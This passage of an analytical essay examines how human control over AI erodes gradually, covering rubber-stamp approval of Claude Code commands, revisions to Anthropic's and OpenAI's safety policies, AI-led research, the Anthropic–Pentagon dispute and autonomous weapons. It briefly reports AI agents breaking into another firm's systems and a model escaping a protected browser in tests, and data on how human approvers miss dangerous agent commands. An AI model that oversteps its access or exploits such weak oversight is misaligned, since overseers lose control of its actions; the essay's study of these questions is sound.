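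Anthropic argued that human approval had already stopped working. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented, so they could say no to something worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips the checks.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

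| What happened to the dangerous command | Number of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Both the person and the checker stopped it | 137 |
| Only the checker stopped it | 800 |
| Only the person stopped it | 6 |
| Neither stopped it | 110 |

The first and last rows follow from Anthropic's totals. They imply that keeping the human approver as well as the checker would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. On these numbers, a firm that kept its staff approving commands would spend a lot of staff time for very little added protection.

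This is a measured case of the "rubber stamping" that Feng and colleagues worried about. However, the testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than usual. Anthropic also designed the test, and it earns more when its agent runs longer. Its other evidence points the same way but is less direct. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful act that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, people who choose different modes may also do different work.

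So the change was probably an improvement for the typical user, and it tightened control in one respect, because the new mode ignores some of the very broad permissions that users had set up. But beginners used to start by approving everything and decide later whether to relax. Now they start with roughly the level of oversight that experienced users had settled on, and may never learn what the agent does when someone is watching each step. The decision has also moved away from the individual user. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, switched on auto mode for all 550 of its employees through a central setting.

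Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when those actions change important live systems, so users who clicked through 97% of requests must now recognise when they should start reading.

### Losing influence when nobody is taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how such changes might add up across a whole society. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough loses some of their work and cooperation, which gives it a reason to stop.

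AI that can do the work more cheaply removes that reason. Competition pushes firms to hand over management to AI, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also predicts. A government that draws its revenue from AI-run industry, and uses AI to administer and police the country, depends less on what its citizens will tolerate. Each change also encourages the others. Firms that have grown rich on AI labour can lobby for rules that favour it, and AI-made news and entertainment can make those rules seem natural. None of this requires anyone to want power or any AI system to disobey. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the loss could become permanent, because people would no longer have the economic and political power to reverse it.

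Some alignment researchers object that this is hard to imagine if AI systems do what their owners intend. An owner with a loyal and very capable AI could ask it where the present course leads and tell it to protect his interests, as he would a good lawyer. People would still own the firms and could vote to tax what the machines produce. On this view, the greater danger from obedient AI is that a few people use it to take power from everyone else. In that case, as in salami tactics, someone would be taking power deliberately.

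The objection is strongest for people who own something. It is weaker for those whose only bargaining power is their work, because a loyal adviser cannot give them a stake they do not have. Good advice also does not ensure that people act together. A director's AI might tell him, correctly, that his industry is heading for a bad outcome and that his firm would only ruin itself by stopping alone. The disagreement is therefore about whether people could coordinate once they saw the danger. The experiments on collective action give some reason to doubt that they could, especially when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

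People also help choose the direction. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers keep concentrating on automation partly because their benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compete, mostly score how accurately an agent completes a task alone. A developer who teaches an agent to ask for help gains nothing on such a test, though people decide what the tests measure and could measure something else.

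Much of the analysis of salami tactics still applies when no one is using them deliberately. Maass's comparison requires only a defender who weighs one step at a time, and the result is the same whether a rival state or a summer holiday produced the step. Only defences that depend on influencing an opponent's decisions, such as tripwires and occasional unpredictable punishment, no longer apply. Firms that would each stop if the others did still need a conspicuous line at which to stop.

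Two signs help distinguish salami tactics from gradual drift. Someone using salami tactics fits the size of each step to what the other side will tolerate, and tries again after a refusal. Users who switch on automatic approval do neither, because they are adjusting to how well the agent works. A company that revises its own safety rules is harder to classify, because it gains from weakening a promise it made, and the people who relied on that promise are mostly outsiders with no vote.

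### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, calling it a public commitment to a framework that would evolve over time. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was a commitment to pause scaling models, or delay their release, whenever the company's ability to build them outstripped its ability to keep them safe. This came close to an all-or-none rule, since the company would stop if the safeguards were not ready, whatever anyone else was doing.

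The policy's changelog shows what happened next. A change that would make sense to someone with no stake in the company is probably a correction. One that depends on what competitors do is a response to rivals. One that removes a small burden from the company, and that few outsiders would bother to contest, has the form of a slice, even if the company's motives were good.

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Best description |
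|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubled the interval between full rounds of tests from three months of improvements to six, and added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly correction |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Slice in form |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Slice in form |
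| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors | Response to rivals, with some correction |

Anthropic justified testing less often by saying that a three-month schedule pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones, and a neutral engineer might well agree. In the same version, the company also took on new duties, including written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards.

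The next two changes are small and technical, and almost nobody outside the field would have objected to them. But version 2.1 dropped the practice of defining each safety level before reaching the one below it. Anthropic called the practice needlessly complex because, it said, dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. Eleven months later, the levels above ASL-3 were still largely undefined.

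Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, the month the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Before then, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to cover, on the reasoning that model theft was a minor part of the danger in question and that few employees could carry it out. That reasoning may be correct, but outsiders could not easily check it, and the change loosened the standard just as the company had to meet it.

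Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious list that the company recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

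Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Second, it had hoped governments would act once the dangers became plain, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

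Anthropic justified these changes by arguing that if a careful developer paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

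Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the danger is contained, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival that takes few precautions. A pause would hurt the company most in that situation, which Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

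Conditional promises can work, as the restraint over gas in Europe did. But a gas attack is obvious, whereas Anthropic's second promise would take effect only if the company had strong evidence about the private safety work of every serious competitor. A company in doubt can always conclude that the condition has not been met.

Version 3.0 was too large and too public to count as a small step. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI called it the most significant update yet. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any AI company worthless. The discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an admission that people could easily have believed the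 company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One participant replied that employees had told him exactly this more than a dozen times.

Anthropic announced the change before any model had made it necessary. It could have kept the old wording and defined the upper levels so that it easily met them, but it said it rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since a company using salami tactics would normally have preferred the quieter route. Yet the public learned of the new policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders were presented with a settled decision. Changes do need approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

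Anthropic's way of recording changes to its policy makes it hard to see how far they have gone. The company commits to listing the differences between each version and the one before, so the baseline moves every time. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after the rewrite. Apart from version 3.0, most versions made modest edits to the previous one, but comparing the first version with the latest would show that the pause has changed.

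Anthropic did pause after dropping the promise. In November 2026, it suspended the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had published no rule for when it would do this, and it can end the suspension when it judges best. A voluntary pause may do as much for safety as a promised one while it lasts, but a competitor cannot rely on it when deciding whether to slow down too.

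The replacement system has also had some success. Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates and grades itself on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated method for finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards and completed the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Goals of this kind can get work done, but they do not stop anything if the work is late.

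### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI kept an alarming risk label but changed its consequences. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company scored each model's danger before and after safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. Longterm Wiki summarizes this as a ban on deploying models rated critical, but omits that the limits applied to the score after safeguards.

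OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company would now rate a model by its capabilities, with two thresholds, High and Critical, and judge separately whether the safeguards were good enough. Safeguards for a High model had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and those for a Critical model had to do so during development as well. The framework also called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

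| Date | Could OpenAI go on developing a Critical model? | Could OpenAI release it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Only if safeguards cut its score to high or lower | Only if safeguards cut its score to medium or lower |
| April 2025 | Only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development | Only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of release |
| September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes, after delaying parts of the work and adding safeguards | Yes, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

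Part of the 2025 rewrite looks like a correction. A single score that combines a model's abilities with its safeguards is confusing, because a dangerous model with strong safeguards could score the same as a harmless one with none. But the old ceiling at least specified how low the remaining danger had to be, whereas "sufficiently" leaves that to OpenAI's leaders, who are advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 text also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. OpenAI wrote this response to competition before the situation had arisen.

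In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a protected web browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system.

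OpenAI kept the 2025 framework's wording of this definition as the model approached it, though the company could have argued for a lower rating. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it began requiring monitoring every time the model used tools inside the company, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The rating was not the only reason, because OpenAI was already tightening its controls after its agents broke into another firm's systems in July. It put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored.

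OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, that it considered the model safe enough to release soon. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, and other layers of protection backed up the refusals. This is a large improvement, but the framework contains no figure for judging whether it was enough. In its *Safety overview*, OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

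More Critical models followed within weeks. In October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on a second one, available to all subscribers on the main paid plans at half its predecessor's price per unit of text. OpenAI gave entering invoices into accounting software as an example of its use. On 5 November the company released a third, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Just over two months earlier, no model had ever reached Critical, the framework's highest danger rating, and by November OpenAI was offering a Critical model for office work.

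Each of the three releases may have been justified, and OpenAI followed its rule as written when it rated Astra Critical. None of the releases was a hidden retreat. But a threshold works partly because people expect something unusual to happen when a model reaches it. To the public, a Critical rating now means that OpenAI has added protections, and few outsiders will expect it to keep a model in the laboratory.

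Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting its safety framework as its models neared thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Anthropic had likewise narrowed its ASL-3 standard in the month it first applied, and rewrote its policy before reaching the levels above. The timing may be innocent, since a company learns what a rule involves only when it has to obey it. Whether the changes loosen or tighten the rules is better evidence than their timing. OpenAI's changes in practice were mostly stricter. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from there to the public, and it had held back a successor to Astra.

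Anthropic and OpenAI each judge for themselves whether they may proceed, even though they want to proceed. Anthropic removed a promise to stop, and OpenAI kept a rule under which it stops until it is satisfied.

### Research that AI leads

Authority may matter most in the building of AI itself, because a system that does this work influences what its successors will be like. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic began to publish an estimate of how far Claude had moved up the job ladder of the company's research staff.

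Anthropic's index gives the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes the lead on a piece of work and people supervise. This is the fourth level on the company's scale of automation. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. If those models misjudge who was in charge of a project, the index will be wrong too, and switching models could change the figure even if the work stayed the same.

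Even an accurate index would offer no obvious place to stop. Nobody has a reason to accept 26 per cent and refuse 27. Half stands out as a number, but reaching it does not change what people can do. AI's share can also pass half without anyone giving up a task. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects and Claude leads 26 of them. The laboratory then adds 50 small experiments that nobody had time for, and lets Claude lead them all. Claude now leads 76 of 150 projects, or 51 per cent, while people lead the same 74 as before.

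The average also doesn't show which projects Claude leads. One company could hand over nine-tenths of its work but keep the choice of what to train next, while another could hand over only a tenth that included that choice. Under a cap on the percentage, the first company would seem more reckless, even though it kept that choice.

Each step also raises the reward for the next one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck inside the company. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a project's code takes 80 hours and reviewing it takes 20. Halving the review would save 10 per cent of the time. If an AI cuts the writing to 8 hours, the project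 takes 28, and halving the review would save about 36 per cent. The reviewers work as they did before, but review now takes up most of the project's time. In the terms of the earlier model, b has grown for the step that would remove a human check.

Anthropic's threshold for research by AI uses a different measure. In the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026, strict safeguards become due when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. An index of who leads the work is a poor guide to that. Claude might lead most projects while a shortage of computing power held back progress, or it might double the pace with a few brilliant ideas while people led nearly everything. In 2025 the company also listed an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research. The 2026 table has no separate row for it, although a new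 row on sabotage covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives wide access.

Both companies have looked for a limit on speed instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic had come to think that rules about dangerous models might need a companion rule about the pace of research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based partly on how well a model predicts text. The industry could raise these limits as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories' scores on this measure are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify the company's figures. Since the companies would expect to move their limits, the value of those limits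 would depend on who decides when to move them.

The only conspicuous point on the scale is its far end, where AI systems improve their successors without human involvement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent this "full recursive self-improvement". The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes how Anthropic had earlier placed itself one stage short of this, in a future where AI does far more of the work and people still choose the direction. A ban on the last stage would be easy to state, but a laboratory could comply with it while handing over almost everything, as long as one person signed each plan. After a few years, that person might be unable to do the research or to tell a good plan from a bad one.

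## States, weapons and surveillance

Armies have a similar problem with formal approval. An officer may approve a strike in a few seconds on a target that software chose. She has formally decided to attack, but she may have had no way of telling whether the software was right. Governments want AI to do more for their own soldiers and police, yet only they can pass laws against this or make treaties about it with a rival.

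### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026 American military and intelligence staff were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Fortune reported in *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) that Anthropic enforced both limits through its contract terms and safeguards inside the model.

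The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to replace both limits with the words "any lawful use". It threatened to drop Claude, to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to force the removal of the safeguards. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

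The Pentagon asked Anthropic for everything at once and met open resistance. Salami tactics would have meant asking for one small exception at a time, and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Insists He Also Has Principles* mentions a report that Anthropic had already granted one, for "defensive weapons". But if Anthropic had agreed to the full request, the Pentagon would not have needed its consent for any later step.

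That evening Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quotes him calling the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". More than 100 Google workers had asked their company for similar limits. However, Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after the memo.

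On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally barred Anthropic from the department's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the first as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California case depended on a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the Washington case depended on a broader law covering "any person".

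Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court was likely to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings before. Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep telling its contractors to remove Claude.

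The episode resembles the version of Weingast's game in which a ruler robs one group and gives the other a share. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work, though it also told the government that it opposed the designation and asked it to offer every laboratory the same terms. But the companies had announced a shared line without settling what any of them would do if the Pentagon punished one for keeping it, and each now knows that a refusal can lead to such punishment.

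### How the wording leaves room for small steps

The two companies described nearly the same limit on weapons, yet the wording changed a good deal between the statements and the contract.

| Source of the wording | Limit on weapons | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26 February | No weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely" | Weapons that leave a person some part |
| The Pentagon's demand | "Any lawful use" | Whatever the law does not forbid, now or later |
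| Sam Altman's memo, 26 February | No "autonomous lethal weapons" | Whatever falls short of "autonomous" |
| The contract he hoped for, in the same memo | No "autonomous offensive weapons" | Defensive weapons |
| OpenAI's contract, 27 February | No use to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | Every case in which no rule requires it |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets a red line against using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause on the same page is narrower, because it applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a government lawyer could argue that this doesn't require human control, in which case the clause would forbid very little.

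OpenAI argues that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later change. The clause OpenAI published does cite the weapons directive by date, but only in a sentence about testing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines whether a contract can do this. Even if it can, it would preserve a rule that was already flexible.

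The technical terms are probably stronger than the legal ones. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, the company operates its own safety checks, and its cleared staff can watch how the military uses the models. An observer can tell whether a model is running on a drone. But the cloud-only limit is incomplete in the political scientist Dan Altman's sense, because a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to weapons elsewhere. OpenAI says its checks and staff would catch this.

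The surveillance terms, by contrast, became stricter. The original contract ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and that this covers data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. That requirement is easy to check, since an agency either has an agreement or doesn't. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the surveillance ban weaker, because a programme aimed at foreigners can collect a great deal about Americans by accident.

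One reason "any lawful use" worried Amodei is that American agencies can buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that powerful AI could assemble this "individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's whole life. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in the phone records of 1.5 million. Each purchase can be legal, and no particular purchase turns a set of records into surveillance. The word "mass" doesn't set a threshold either, because no number between one person and the whole population stands out.

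Anthropic's limit on weapons is also imprecise. Amodei accepted partially autonomous weapons, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to defence but that today's systems were too unreliable. Reliability improves gradually, so the company would one day have to decide how much is enough. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, so better software does not weaken that objection.

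Pentagon officials also asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States, according to a Washington Post account repeated by Gizmodo. Amodei reportedly told them to call and ask, though Anthropic denies it. Hardly anybody would object to this exception, just as few people would have objected to using nuclear weapons only against an invasion fleet off Quemoy. A supplier that means to allow such a use should write the exception down beforehand, because nobody can negotiate one while a missile is in flight.

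### Whether law or suppliers should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is stronger than the accompanying insults suggest. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a department's budget, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Defence officials told Axios that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into service. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, and they feared that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment. Anthropic denied that it would.

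Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saying on television in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and asking who supplies a war department if not weapons developers. His description makes the restrictions sound much broader than the two exceptions Amodei described.

The appeals court accepted much of the Pentagon's concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the court: Claude's refusals when one agency's researchers put questions to it, and a statement by Anthropic to officials that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon said people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply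 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the model after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every supplier trains its own models, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which boasts that it keeps full control over its safety checks.

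Anthropic agrees with part of the Pentagon's argument. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) he called on Congress to set the limits. They disagree about what should happen until the law sets those limits. The Pentagon holds that anything Congress has not forbidden is allowed. This rule favors the party that wants to use the technology wherever the law has a gap, even though it sounds neutral, and the Pentagon can also rewrite its own policies without a vote. Anthropic's position lets a company fill the gaps, and a company can change its terms even more easily than a government can change a directive.

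A supplier's refusal is also a weak limit where other suppliers will agree. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. By November, Michael said the military no longer used Claude for war activities. Despite Anthropic's refusal and exclusion, the military bought AI from companies with different terms.

### From approving each strike to supervising many

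The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. In 2018 the American delegation told the UN talks that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because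 no single level of judgment suits every situation.

So the Pentagon could greatly weaken human control without breaking the rule. As an invented example, suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and one operator must approve every strike.

| Drones per operator | Decisions per hour | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 120 | 30 seconds |
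| 60 | 360 | 10 seconds |

If a proper check takes two minutes, an operator can manage five drones. With twenty, she can properly check only a quarter of the targets, although she still approves every strike. Her checks begin to fall short at the sixth drone, but nothing clearly marks that point. Once she is the bottleneck, the commander has a good reason to let the drones fire unless she stops them, which would change her role from approving strikes to vetoing them.

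Something like the lower rows may already have happened. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' description is right, people approved the strikes, but their approval was almost no check on the system.

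The human veto has also failed in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot could work largely automatically while a crew watched. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that the crews had been trained to trust the software. Like the testers who approved dangerous commands for Claude Code, the crews could stop the system but had little practice in questioning it.

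In Ukraine, jamming has created another reason to reduce human control of attack drones. A pilot steers the drone by radio, and the enemy jams the signal as the drone nears its target. If software can keep track of a target the pilot has already chosen, the drone can still hit it. That seems a modest change, because a person picked the target. The next version might find the target again after losing sight of it, and a later one might look for a replacement if the first target has gone. Each change would fix a real failure, but by the last one the drone would be choosing what to attack.

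Outsiders can rarely tell how much control over attacks an army has handed to machines. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how large a role a person played in a given attack. The wreckage looks the same whether or not an operator pressed a button, so a state that has let a weapon attack without human control can deny it.

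### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group spent the last three years on a draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working document, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, and proposes "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Including both "judgement" and "control" satisfies both camps, and "context-appropriate" qualifies the requirement as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

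The group closed one gap well. At its September 2026 session, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. A state therefore can't take a weapon outside the definition by promising to use it only with human approval.

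The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" when they have identified a particular formation themselves, but not when they name a class of targets from which the machine picks. For example, an officer might order a machine to destroy six tanks the officer has seen, then any tank in the same battalion, then any tank in the valley. The last order clearly leaves the choice to the machine. Whether the second does depends on how well the officer knows the battalion, and an army could argue about that for years.

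Turkey's delegate then stated for the record that, in her government's view, the text's references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing law and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that reads the text this way can join the consensus without changing its practice.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. The treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block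 a decision.

Until then the experts had mainly discussed possible elements of an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they may now develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding treaty was "still open". A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate one.

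Two years matter here because the situation keeps changing. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), urged governments to act before these weapons "become entrenched in military practice". In Maass's model, armies that train and plan around a weapon make it harder to give up and lower the chance that anyone can reverse the change. The 163 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the landmine treaty.

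In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). Such a ban is easier to state than a required level of human judgment, although a weapon that targets vehicles will also kill the people inside them.

### Nuclear launch and the steps before it

The United States and China have agreed on a much clearer line. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Either a person or a machine decides to launch, so there is no degree of control to measure. The line is also close to one that governments already treat as special, the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. And the two leaders gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it, since few rulers would want to hand over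 that decision whatever their rival did.

Neither country can check that the other complies. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. The two governments also gave up little by agreeing to it, so it is poor evidence that they would accept a limit that put them at a disadvantage.

The bigger weakness of a commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is how little it covers. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more missiles and that the system was new. Petrov's job was to judge the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace him with software and still keep the commitment.

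Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. When it sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

0.99 × 0.000001 / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001)

which is about 1 per cent. A president who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may think that an attack is almost certain. He makes the decision himself, and the machine has in effect made it for him. An experienced officer can correct for this, as Petrov did, if he still has the job and the time.

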